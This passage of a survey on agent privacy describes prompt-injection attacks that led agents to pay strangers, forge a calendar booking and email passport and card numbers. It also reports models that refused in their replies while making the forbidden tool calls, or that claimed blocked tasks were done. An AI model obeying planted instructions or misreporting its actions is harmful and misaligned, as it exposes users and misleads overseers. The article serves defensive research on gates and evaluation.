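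| Setting | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The ordinary tasks had no attacker, so the last two columns show legitimate work lost. The drops in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance. In Slack, the gate made the agent almost useless. Users there often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, which requires the agent to open a link it found by reading. Links planted by an attacker reach the agent the same way, so the rule treats both kinds of link alike.

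### Rules about what happened earlier

A NOMOS rule tests a named condition at the moment of the call. Other systems can express longer histories.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records a run as a graph of events. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. People write policies in Datalog, the simple logic language that an earlier project used for crowdsourced privacy norms, or have a model translate them. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which lets a short policy follow influence through any number of steps:

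```text
FromSecret(e)  if  e is a sensitive file
FromSecret(e)  if  e depends on d, and FromSecret(d)
Deny(a)        if  a emails an outsider, and FromSecret(a)
```

This simplified example is prone to label creep, and FORGE's results show how much that can reduce task completion. On AgentDojo, an agent whose only defense was a repeated reminder of the user's request completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks and fell for 14.1% of attacks. A strict policy based on such labels cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. With a policy that instead checked where each recipient or other target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

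Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take the policy from the user's request instead of a company document. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the request and the tools' documentation and writes a pattern of permitted calls. It sees no emails or web pages, so an attacker cannot influence it through them. In Sapien's notation, a policy for the clinic task might read:

```text
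list_events . get_location . book_appointment@slot .
send_email(to="team.lead@example.com",
           body=PREDICATE(late_notice))
```

The dots mean "then", and `@slot` stores the result of the booking. The predicate `late_notice` is a short program that can compare the time in the email with the stored slot and ask a model a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text give a reason for the lateness?" An attacker may fool the model, but the email can still go only to the team lead, and only after the booking.

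Across four models, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without a policy. To measure security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every yes-or-no check. The policies still ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo. They ruled out 62–85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task needed. More than four-fifths of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, such as putting false statements in a file that the agent was supposed to write.

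Sapien loses less legitimate work than NOMOS partly because it can write a rule for the task at hand, such as allowing a reply to whoever sent a given message. But writing the policy took an average of 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task, while a NOMOS decision takes microseconds. A company's standing rules do not appear in a user's request, so an employer wanting to keep health information out of work email would need a second gate.

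Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, enforce the written instructions that come with skills. Their main example is a driving system in which one skill estimates how the camera has moved and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The rule is that an intermediate result must pass validation before another skill uses it:

$$\Box\big(\mathrm{reqVal}(x)\wedge\mathrm{consume}(x)\Rightarrow\Diamond^{-}\,\mathrm{valid}(x)\big)$$

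$\Box$ means "always", and $\Diamond^{-}$ means "at some earlier point". If a skill consumes an object *x* that requires validation, an earlier event must have validated *x*. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but not the motion estimate. A check that looked only for "a validation step" would have passed the run, but VIGIL tracks which object each step validated. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct.

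VIGIL phrases each policy in terms of the actions and values that appear in the run, so the translation stays close to what the software can observe. This approach needs care when an event is absent. If a run contains no record of consent, the user may not have consented, or the application may have no way of recording consent. The gate should block the call if the user has not consented. If the application cannot record consent, the compiler should report the rule as unsupported to the policy's author, because blocking every call would hide the problem.

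### Where translations go wrong

Some errors occur because a rule names a tool or argument that does not exist. None of the 132 NOMOS candidates named a nonexistent tool, but nine read an argument that their tool did not take. A precondition with this error blocks the tool permanently, which somebody will notice, while a prohibition with the same error never blocks anything. In one of Sapien's policies, a misspelt parameter left the real parameter unrestricted.

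Translations can also confuse what an agent must do, may do and must not do. The airline policy lists circumstances in which a customer can cancel, such as within 24 hours of booking. To enforce this permission, the compiler has to turn it into a ban on cancelling when none of those circumstances applies. The compiler got this step wrong for a telecoms clause that required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. It produced a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue.

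That rule passed every static check because its tool, predicate and arguments all existed. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations and counting how often the rule would have blocked calls in successful runs. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same predicate also gated a tool for restoring a phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls and appeared correct. Replaying old conversations takes little effort, and any developer with records of past runs could do it, though it cannot assess a tool that those runs never called.

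Compiling the same text twice may also produce different rules. Two compilations of the airline policy with the same model gave ten rules and eight. In two compilations of the travel policy, the rules for creating calendar events differed. One checked that the user had named the event, and the other checked only that the user had asked for some change. With the looser rule, an attacker's hidden instruction got the agent to create a false hotel booking in the calendar of a user who had only asked for an email. Voting among five runs reduces this variation but evidently does not remove it.

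Even when code implements a written policy faithfully, the policy may not express what its author meant. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent responded to a hidden instruction by sending the user's money to somebody in the transaction history. The gate allowed these payments because the written policy permits payments to known payees. The author presumably meant to permit only those the user wanted. The first version of the policy was too strict because it required a separate confirmation message, which the benchmark's users never send. The researchers changed it after seeing ordinary tasks fail.

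### What a correct translation would be

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives a definition of success. The written policy and the formal one should agree on whether to allow an action in every state the system can reach. This can be written as

$$\forall s,a:\quad N_I(s,a)=\text{allow}\;\Longleftrightarrow\;P_I(s,a)=\text{allow}$$

where $N$ is the natural-language policy, $P$ is the formal policy, $s$ is a state and $a$ is an action. The subscript $I$ stands for a stock of named predicates and their interpretations. Without it the definition has no clear meaning, because a text that forbids sharing "sensitive" data gives no verdict on a particular email until somebody has settled what is sensitive.

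The airline policy shows how much depends on $I$. NOMOS and FORGE both translated it, and they disagree about at least two clauses:

| Clause | In NOMOS | In FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| The user must confirm a change before the agent makes it | Each confirmation covers one attempt | A confirmation anywhere in the user's earlier messages is enough, for any reservation |
| Basic economy flights cannot be modified | Blocks every call to the flight-change tool | Allows cabin upgrades and blocks changes of flight or date |

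FORGE is right about the second clause, because another part of the policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin. Yu and colleagues measured violations with hand-written rules that contained the same mistake as the compiled ones, so the comparison could not reveal it. They found the mistake by using a second model and the transcripts to review individual refusals.

The first clause is harder to interpret. If a user says "yes" to three announced changes, it is unclear whether the agent has one confirmation or three. When Yu and colleagues let one confirmation cover everything the agent had announced, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate fell from 66.3% to 36.8%, even though its behaviour had not changed. The gate still made a large difference under this reading, but a reported violation rate means little unless readers know how the clause was interpreted.

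A predicate's name can also suggest a stricter check than its program performs. For actions other than payments, `action_requested_by_user` is true if the user's messages contain a word such as "update" or "pay", or point the agent to a document to act on. It doesn't test whether the user requested that particular action. A lawyer who reviewed only the rule file would probably approve the predicate. Yu and colleagues published every rule but kept the predicates' programs private, so outsiders cannot check all the interpretations.

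*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three open problems: choosing the predicates, reliably checking that the text and code agree, and building translators that come with a limit on how far the two can diverge. Palumbo and colleagues make a practical start by checking that each requirement in the text has a formal rule and that each formal rule has a basis in the text. They acknowledge that the translation still has no formal guarantee.

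Using another model as the judge does not solve the problem either. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review 160 calls that their hand-written rules had assessed. The model agreed with the rules about half the time, which was no better than chance for this sample. Of the 77 disagreements over clauses that the rules covered, 43 came from different readings of the policy and 30 were factual errors by the model. The rules had missed a real violation in three others, and one remained unresolved.

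### Compiling the clinic's consent rule

A tool call lacks most of the facts needed to check the rule "Do not share health information without consent", even though that rule is shorter than the one about car windows.

| What the gate must establish | Possible source | In the call? |
|---|---|---|
| The call sends text to another person | The tool's name and the `to` field | Yes |
| That person is her team lead | A company directory | No, only an address |
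| The text contains health information | A classifier or another model | No |
| The information is about her | A classifier or another model | No |
| She agreed to tell him this detail | Her messages, or a recorded consent event | No |

A compiler with a fixed vocabulary would have to reject this clause or choose the nearest predicate it has. In NOMOS, the nearest predicate checks whether the user named the recipient. If she typed her team lead's address, both versions of the email pass. If she wrote "my team lead" and the assistant looked up the address, a strict match could block both. Neither result depends on whether the email mentions physiotherapy. Similarly, in one of the travel tests, the agent followed an attacker's instruction and emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers. The gate allowed the email because the user had named the recipient's address in the original request.

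One solution is to replace the rule with a stricter one that software can check, such as "send no email until the user has confirmed its text". The software then needs only a record of the text the user saw and their answer. But the stricter rule would interrupt the user for every email, even harmless ones, and Yan's experiment on permission prompts found that people often approve things they should not.

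Palumbo and colleagues tried another solution in a case much like the clinic's. A manager's agent asks a man's personal agent when he is free that week. The personal agent's first draft mentions doctor's appointments, a family dinner and stress about a failed client pitch. A FORGE rule has a model check whether the draft explains why he is unavailable. The model finds that it does, so the gate blocks the reply. The personal agent then rewrites the draft without seeing the original records again, and the manager's agent receives only the times.

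This adds the missing test for the content, but the test relies on a model's judgement. The researchers note that a cleverly worded medical detail could pass it, and they have not measured how often that happens under attack. The rule also doesn't account for consent. If the user in the clinic example had written "tell him it's for physio", a rule like this would still block the reason.

To restore consent, the policy would need an exception based on an event that the gate can observe. The same deployment has such an exception for project data, which can go to a client only after a vice-president's approval appears in the event graph. For the clinic email, the confirmation button suggested earlier could supply that event, provided that her click permits sharing only the sentence about physiotherapy, and only with her team lead.

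## Leaving the judgement to the model

The rule that keeps physiotherapy out of the clinic email already depends on a model to judge whether the sentence explains her absence. A developer could go further and let the assistant's own model make the whole decision. The model would work out what she agreed to, who the recipient is and whether the disclosure is appropriate, then write the short email, so no gate would have to stop the long one.

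### How developers word the instruction

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask their models for this kind of judgement. A model should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules", according to an Anthropic statement reported by Fortune (2026). In the company's constitution, Askell and colleagues describe good values as genuine care combined with practical wisdom, rather than as a fixed set of correct values. They think firm rules make most sense where errors are severe, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model. Emailing someone's health information arguably meets all three conditions, because the sender can't take the email back, models misjudge such cases fairly often, and a curious colleague could keep pressing the assistant for the reason.

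OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks models to exercise good judgement where their instructions are silent, while staying faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the new guidance on social norms and context. An older principle for agents, from September 2025, appears in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Each leaves something open in the clinic example:

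| What OpenAI asks for | What the assistant still has to decide |
|---|---|
| Act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement" | Whether mentioning physiotherapy was implicit agreement to pass it on |
| Follow relevant social and professional norms | Whether to follow the office custom of explaining lateness or the custom of keeping health private |
| Use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want | Whether it matters that she told her team lead about her back last spring |

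Another of the 2025 principles, that agents should prefer reversible approaches, helps more, although it isn't about privacy. The assistant can add the reason later but can't take it back once it's sent, so the principle favours the short email.

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. This is a weakness for cases like the clinic email, where two careful readers of the same guidance could defend different messages.

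The companies also admit that their models do not always behave as described. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution. OpenAI states that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). A developer who relies on a model's judgement therefore has to measure it.

### Asking the model to judge each flow first

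Adding a reminder about privacy to the prompt is the easiest way to try to improve that judgement, but it doesn't achieve much. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privacy in Action* on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which an agent has already read private material and must take a final action, such as sending an email. With a prompt asking for "the highest level of discretion", a model still leaked private details in 33.1% of cases, though it classified such information correctly 98% of the time when asked. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

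Their method, PrivacyChecker, makes the model reason about privacy before it acts. The prompt asks the model to list every information flow that the task involves, giving the five parameters of contextual integrity for each. The model then answers yes or no to whether each flow is appropriate, with a short reason, and leaves out or generalises whatever received a "no". For the clinic email, the result might be:

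```text
FLOW 1   assistant -> team lead
         arrival time, at her request            appropriate: yes
FLOW 2   assistant -> team lead
         physiotherapy, mentioned in passing     appropriate: no
ACTION   "She will be in at about 10:30."
```

The next table compares PrivacyChecker with the reminder alone. A language model rated helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leaks with reminder | Leaks with PrivacyChecker | Change in helpfulness |
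|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 to 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 to 2.45 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 to 2.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 37.5% | 15.9% | 2.65 to 2.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 to 2.65 |

The method cut leaks by about four-fifths with DeepSeek-R1 but only two-fifths with the smallest Qwen model. The two models that leaked least also lost the most helpfulness. Emptier messages explain little of the drop in leaks, however, because the leak rates barely change when the count includes only responses rated as helpful.

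Qwen3-14B's leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6% when the researchers told it to judge the flows without writing down its verdicts. Giving GPT-4o a correct list of flows cut its leak rate from 8.3% to 4.3%, so part of the difficulty lies in describing what is about to happen. Adding a guideline based on US privacy law helped GPT-4o slightly but did not help Qwen3-14B.

The researchers also read all 36 of DeepSeek-R1's remaining failures. In 18, the model had identified the sensitive flow but judged it acceptable. In 11, it had correctly judged the flow inappropriate but included the information anyway. It missed the flow in 3, and the other 4 were due to unreliable scoring. A developer could catch the 11 by comparing the final message with the model's judgements, but catching the 18 would require a better judge of which flows are acceptable.

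### Training on synthetic cases and on human annotations

Training can change the model's judgement. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lan and colleagues (2025) applied this to contextual integrity with only about 700 synthetic cases. Each case lists some strings that the response should contain and others that it should withhold, and the score depends on which of them appear.

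This kind of reward takes little compute and is easy to inspect, and a response gets no reward for just sounding careful. But like any word search, if the value to withhold were "physiotherapy", it would miss "after treatment for her back". In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) object that a language model also wrote the lists, so the training involves no human judgement. They add that Lan and colleagues' cases do not cover agents that call tools or keep memories.

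PrivacyAlign replaces the lists with 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Three language models generated scenarios in which an agent reads emails, calendars and other records before taking a final action. The researchers kept the scenarios in which an agent leaked something and paired two possible final actions for each, giving 1,350 pairs. Annotators marked whether each action leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. Without the second question, an agent could score well by sending an empty message. Annotators also chose the better action and explained why.

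During training, a language model acts as the judge and sees what people wrote about the two original actions for that scenario. It uses their comments to compare new responses with each other. If the model being trained writes *K* responses, the reward for response *i* is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}m_{ij}$$

where $m_{ij}$, between −2 and +2, is how strongly the judge prefers response *i* to response *j*. The judge scores each pair in both orders, because the order of two texts can affect a model's preference.

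Suppose an annotator had written of the clinic email, "Her boss doesn't need to know it's medical." The judge could apply that comment to "after treatment for her back", although the two share only the word "her". Small open models trained this way moved closer to people's privacy judgements on the new test set and on existing benchmarks. The judge still has to interpret the comments, so its errors can enter the reward.

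### How far people agree on the right answer

Any such training inherits the disagreements among its annotators. In PrivacyAlign, two people who judged the same item gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time:

| Question | Agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is better? | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Does this action leak sensitive information? | 78.4% | 0.56 |
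| Does it omit something the task needs? | 75.8% | 0.12 |

The last figure is low partly because annotators marked only 16.5% of actions as omitting anything. Two people who each answered "yes" at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time. Annotators also saw only the story, the instruction and the two actions, and it is hard to tell what an email should have included without the agent's full trace.

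These figures limit how well any model could do. Suppose a share *m* of people hold the majority view of a case, and annotators answer independently. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$, and for leaks

$$m^2+(1-m)^2=0.784\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx 0.88$$

A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore match a randomly chosen person on about 88% of leak questions. Some cases surely divide people more than others, which lowers the figure. A claim that a model matches individuals' privacy judgements 95% of the time raises questions about how the researchers chose the cases.

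Selection also affects agreement in PrivacyAlign, but the direction is unclear. The cases exclude messages so harmless that no agent would get them wrong, which should lower agreement. They also exclude pairs in which the three language models did not agree that at least one action leaked. People may find those cases hardest, so excluding them may raise agreement. The annotators also didn't know anyone in the scenarios. Even if most of them thought it acceptable for a team lead to hear about physiotherapy, that wouldn't settle whether this woman wants her team lead to know.

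When annotators split evenly, an agent should probably learn to ask its user. A reward based on preferences teaches it to choose a side instead, unless asking is one of the responses annotators can pick.

### What probing shows about the five parameters

A model that leaks private information may lack the relevant distinctions or may fail to use them. Researchers can investigate this by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) probed four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards.

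Researchers wrote 500 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair contained the same information but differed in recipient and transmission principle, so that one flow was appropriate and the other was not. A probe trained on synthetic scenarios also worked on a separate benchmark, scoring up to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then varied the information type, recipient and transmission principle one at a time, using five possible values for each. For each parameter, they found the part of the activations that best separated its five values. That part identified the parameter's values almost perfectly but did no better than chance (20%) for the other two. The models therefore represent these three parameters separately, much as the theory does.

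This is weaker evidence that the model represents privacy norms than it may seem. A model could distinguish a doctor from an employer by representing who the recipient is, without representing what the recipient should be told. The test also leaves out the sender and the subject, which the researchers think identify the parties but don't determine whether a flow is appropriate. The friend's hospital visit in the user's calendar suggests that the subject does matter, because whom the assistant may tell depends on whose visit it is.

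The representations did not prevent leaks. Llama-3.1-8B still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Steering, which means adjusting the model's activations, cut that rate to 5% when applied along all three parameters at once. Steering along one parameter alone made leaks more common, and extending the method to all five raised Llama-2's leak rate from 52% to 88%. This sensitivity makes steering hard to recommend as a safeguard yet. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

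### When the policy allows several readings

Better privacy judgement would not resolve unclear wording in policies. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl et al., 2026) studied this problem with Amazon's real return policy. The policy accepts items in "unused condition", for example, but doesn't make clear whether that includes shoes a customer has tried on indoors. The researchers built 40 return requests that depended on such ambiguities and combined each with 10 simulated customers. Four models each acted as the customer service agent in all 400 scenarios, with seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a refusal and a transfer to a human.

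All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Running the same model again could also change the result. Two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, and two runs of the open model GPT-OSS-120B only 28.6%, so a customer's refund could depend on which run they got. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 4.2%, because four agents are less likely to all agree than two.

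The policy itself seems ambiguous. Two people who marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially. Giving the agents a definite rule for each ambiguity raised their average score for following the policy by 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

Personality also affected the results. Simulated customers who were highly extraverted or neurotic got slightly more favourable treatment than agreeable ones, and agents told to be direct refused more refunds than agents told to be very helpful. The correlations with customers' personalities were only about 0.1 or less, and the decisions concerned shoe returns rather than privacy. But if privacy judgements vary in the same way, an assistant might withhold the medical reason from a polite team lead and reveal it to a persistent one.

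### Judgement or a fixed gate

In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) argue for judgement on the strong claim that no predefined rule can be generic enough for every combination of contexts. The clinic example partly supports them. The counts-as rule about naming a treatment missed "Her back is bad again", and the gate that looked for reasons would have blocked any mention of physiotherapy even if she had written "tell him it's for physio". A capable model could handle both sentences without a new rule. It might also detect when repeated late Thursdays would reveal a course of treatment.

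Fixed gates have the advantage of always giving the same verdict on the same facts, and a developer can sometimes prove that a certain kind of call will never go through. An auditor can also find the rule that allowed a disclosure and ask who wrote it. A model's stated reasons are a poor substitute for such a rule. In PrivacyChecker's 11 contradictory cases, a log of the model's verdicts would have looked compliant even though the message leaked.

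Relying on judgement alone is also risky because small error rates add up over a long task. Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, in which every sensitive fact had a list of people allowed to know it. The models handled between 68.1% and 89.5% of individual steps without a privacy failure, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Those totals are close to what independent errors would produce over six steps ($0.895^6$ is about 0.51), and an assistant used every day takes far more steps than that.

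The two approaches overlap, because a gate that handles free text usually relies on a model's labels, and so does any proof about what the gate blocks. They differ in how much damage a mistake can do. If a model only labels text for a gate, a wrong label may let one sentence through to a recipient the gate already allows, whereas a model that controls the whole call can mistakenly send anything to anyone. So a developer should probably fix the recipient in code wherever the task makes clear who it is, and leave the wording to the model.

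### Designs that combine them

Staab and colleagues propose PrivacyFlow, a system that separates planning from execution. Before acting, the model rates how sensitive each piece of information is and identifies where it came from and why the task needs it. It then predicts what the recipient could infer, given what they probably know already, and weighs the remaining risk against the value of completing the task. The result is a plan that shares less, a refusal, or a question to the user.

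PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a detected violation by 22 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. A basic privacy instruction changed the share of safe steps by at most 3.2 points, and sometimes lowered it. When PrivacyFlow could ask questions, it completed more authorised tasks but returned some decisions to the user. It still relies on the model's judgement, because nothing outside the model sets the limits of its plan.

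A developer could add those limits with a gate. For the clinic email, the work might be divided like this:

| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Only one message may go out, and only to her team lead's address | Gate |
| Whether the draft reveals anything about her health, directly or by implication | A model that sees the draft and her request |
| Whether the final text contains anything that the model marked as inappropriate | A separate check after drafting |
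| Whether to give the reason, if her request is unclear | The user |

The system also needs a way to recognise an unclear request. The developer could ask the model how confident it is. Another option, suggested by the repeated runs in DRIP-R, is to run the judgement several times and send the question to the user if the verdicts differ. This wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, and it multiplies the computation needed for each decision. The method would fit the clinic example reasonably well, because the assistant can send the arrival time at once and ask about the reason afterwards.

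## Finding violations that a passing check hides

A developer who divides the work between a gate and a model still has to test whether the combination works. Most tests examine one part of a run, such as the reply, the last email or a single tool call, and an agent can pass while breaking the same rule elsewhere. Since 2024, researchers have measured several such mismatches between test results and behavior, but not in the leading models of late 2026, so their percentages are probably out of date. What a check misses, though, depends more on what it examines than on the model.

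### Judging a disclosure correctly and then making it

A model can recognise a disclosure as wrong and still make it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *PrivacyLens*, the benchmark on which Wang and colleagues later tested PrivacyChecker. Each case starts from an information flow that breaks a US privacy norm. In one, an assistant finds a lunch with a recruiter in John's calendar and must email John's manager. The researchers asked each model whether sharing the sensitive item would be acceptable. They then gave the model a record of the steps taken so far and had it take the final action.

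| Model | Judged the disclosure correctly | Leaked in the final action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% |

These models are now old, though GPT-4o showed a similar gap in 2025. The comparison also overstates the models' judgement, because the right answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Each question named the sensitive item, whereas a model writing an email has to notice it unprompted, so some of the gap may come from inattention. Inattention can't explain all of it, because models sometimes raised privacy in their written reasoning and leaked the information anyway.

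The leak check can also miss violations. It looks for particular sensitive items in the final action, so it passed messages in which Llama 3 8B told the recipient to look at the user's page in Notion, a note-taking app, even though that page could reveal far more than one item. The results also don't show what the other models would have read in the earlier steps, because GPT-4 carried out those steps in every run.

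### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for a more direct contradiction, in which a model declines a request in its reply but makes the forbidden tool call in the same run. They tested six models with simulated tools in six fields, including finance, education and law. Of the 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 had requests that the model should have refused and 3,887 had legitimate requests.

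For a run $x$, let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempted. $R(x)$ means that the final reply refuses, and $P(x)$ that it contains personal data the researchers had planted in the tools. The two main measures are

$$\mathrm{GAP}(x)=R(x)\wedge\neg P(x)\wedge F(x)\neq\varnothing$$

$$\mathrm{LEAK}(x)=P(x)\wedge F(x)\neq\varnothing$$

A GAP run looks safe to anyone who reads only the reply. In a LEAK run, the personal data also reaches the user. Each model ran under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that added a safety reminder, and one that encouraged tool use.

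| Model | No forbidden call: neutral | No forbidden call: safety reminder | No forbidden call: tools encouraged | GAP runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1–4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7–28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 4–8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 1–7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6–9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4–8% |

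The safety reminder helped every model but still left 219 GAP runs. A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate isn't reassuring by itself. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is a more useful measure. When the prompt encouraged tool use, that share was 79% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals) and 7% for Claude. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the reply showed "[REDACTED]" while the tool call's arguments contained the real values.

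Claude's lead in the table is also hard to interpret because it made no tool call in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Making no call is right when the model should refuse the request, but the 74% figure doesn't show whether Claude recognised those requests or just used tools less.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tested a gate that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. Under the neutral prompt, it cut the share of LEAK runs by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how many runs contained a forbidden attempt. That measure could hardly have detected deterrence, because the model encounters the gate only when the gate denies a call, and that call already counts as an attempt. They still interpret the result as a lack of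 deterrence. A fairer test would announce the gate in advance or count attempts after the first denial. They report early signs that after a denial some models stop, others try different tools, and a few claim to have finished the blocked task.

A developer who logs only the calls that took effect will see no violations, even if the agent attempts one in every run and the gate blocks it.

### Why a refusal in chat may not carry over

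Two papers from October 2026 examine the cause in smaller open models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. They measured how often a refusal failed to carry over:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

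With ordinary wording, this share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. The lowest share again reflects inactivity. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The researchers then looked inside the models for a pattern of activations associated with refusal. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat reversed 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B. In most reversals, the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the failure. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of having tools, because only the requests in the tool versions mentioned tools.

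In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages. When the models called the tool for a harmful request, they also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. Training models to refuse in text made some of them more careful with the tool, so the two behaviours are connected, but it did not eliminate unsafe calls.

The opposite mismatch also occurred. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 8% of harmful requests, yet 67% of its responses were harmful, because it usually answered from its own knowledge. An inspector who read only the tool calls would have passed most of the harmful runs.

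### A clean output after a careless run

Comparing a reply with a tool call still misses much of what happens to the data. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tracks the data through the whole run in 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can open her email, calendar, contacts and files. The model under test carries out every step itself, unlike in PrivacyLens. The researchers marked which data was appropriate in Emma's instruction, the agent's queries, the tools' responses and the final output. A language model then judged each flow using the five parameters of contextual integrity.

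In tests of seven OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the final output leaked something inappropriate in 24% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the model, but 82% to 94% of scenarios contained a violation somewhere in the run. In one scenario, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The calendar returns a fertility appointment, and her inbox returns messages about IVF. The run contains a violation even if the message to her manager mentions neither.

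Most violations occurred in Emma's instructions and the tools' responses. The researchers wrote the instructions and placed sensitive items where a careless agent would come across them, so the high totals partly reflect how they built the scenarios. The totals also depend on the judge. A keyword search found violations during the run in 53% of GPT-5's scenarios, while the language model judge found them in 82%. The researchers plausibly attribute the difference to context that keywords miss, but they report no comparison with human judgements.

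### Is unneeded reading a violation?

AgentSCOPE counts data that the agent read without needing it, even if the agent never shared it, while PrivacyLens counts only what the final action reveals. If Emma's assistant read more than it needed but sent a message saying only that she was sick, the message would pass PrivacyLens and the run would fail AgentSCOPE.

There is a good case for checking what an agent reads as well as what it sends. Reading counts as processing under the GDPR, so data minimisation applies to it, and the data stays in the model's input for later steps. Ngong and colleagues want to distinguish privacy that a system preserves by design from privacy that it preserves by accident, which a check of the final message can't do. Cartagena and Teixeira go further, arguing that a forbidden query can itself be the violation, because it reaches the data source as soon as it runs,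 whatever the model does with the answer.

The case against counting this as a violation is that the user gave the assistant access to her calendar and it passed nothing on. A human assistant looking for a free morning would see the other appointments too, and few people would call that a breach of privacy. Under contextual integrity, a flow of information from her calendar to her own assistant may be entirely appropriate. Sometimes the agent can't avoid seeing extra information, because the tool returns whole days or whole messages. A measure that almost every run fails also can't separate careful agents from careless ones.

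How much unneeded reading exposes depends largely on who ends up with the data. If the model runs on her phone and the app deletes tool results after the task, the reading exposes very little. If the results stay in a company's logs, the company becomes a new recipient of facts such as her friend's hospital visit.

A tester can avoid settling the question by reporting disclosures and unneeded reading separately. The tester can also record whether a narrower call was available, which helps show whether the agent or the tool needs fixing. In the clinic example, the agent could have requested only Thursday but requested the whole week, so it was at fault. If the calendar tool could return only whole weeks, the developer would need to change the tool.

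### Permission to read and permission to pass on

An agent may have every right to read a fact and no right to put it in a particular tool call. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, write this distinction as

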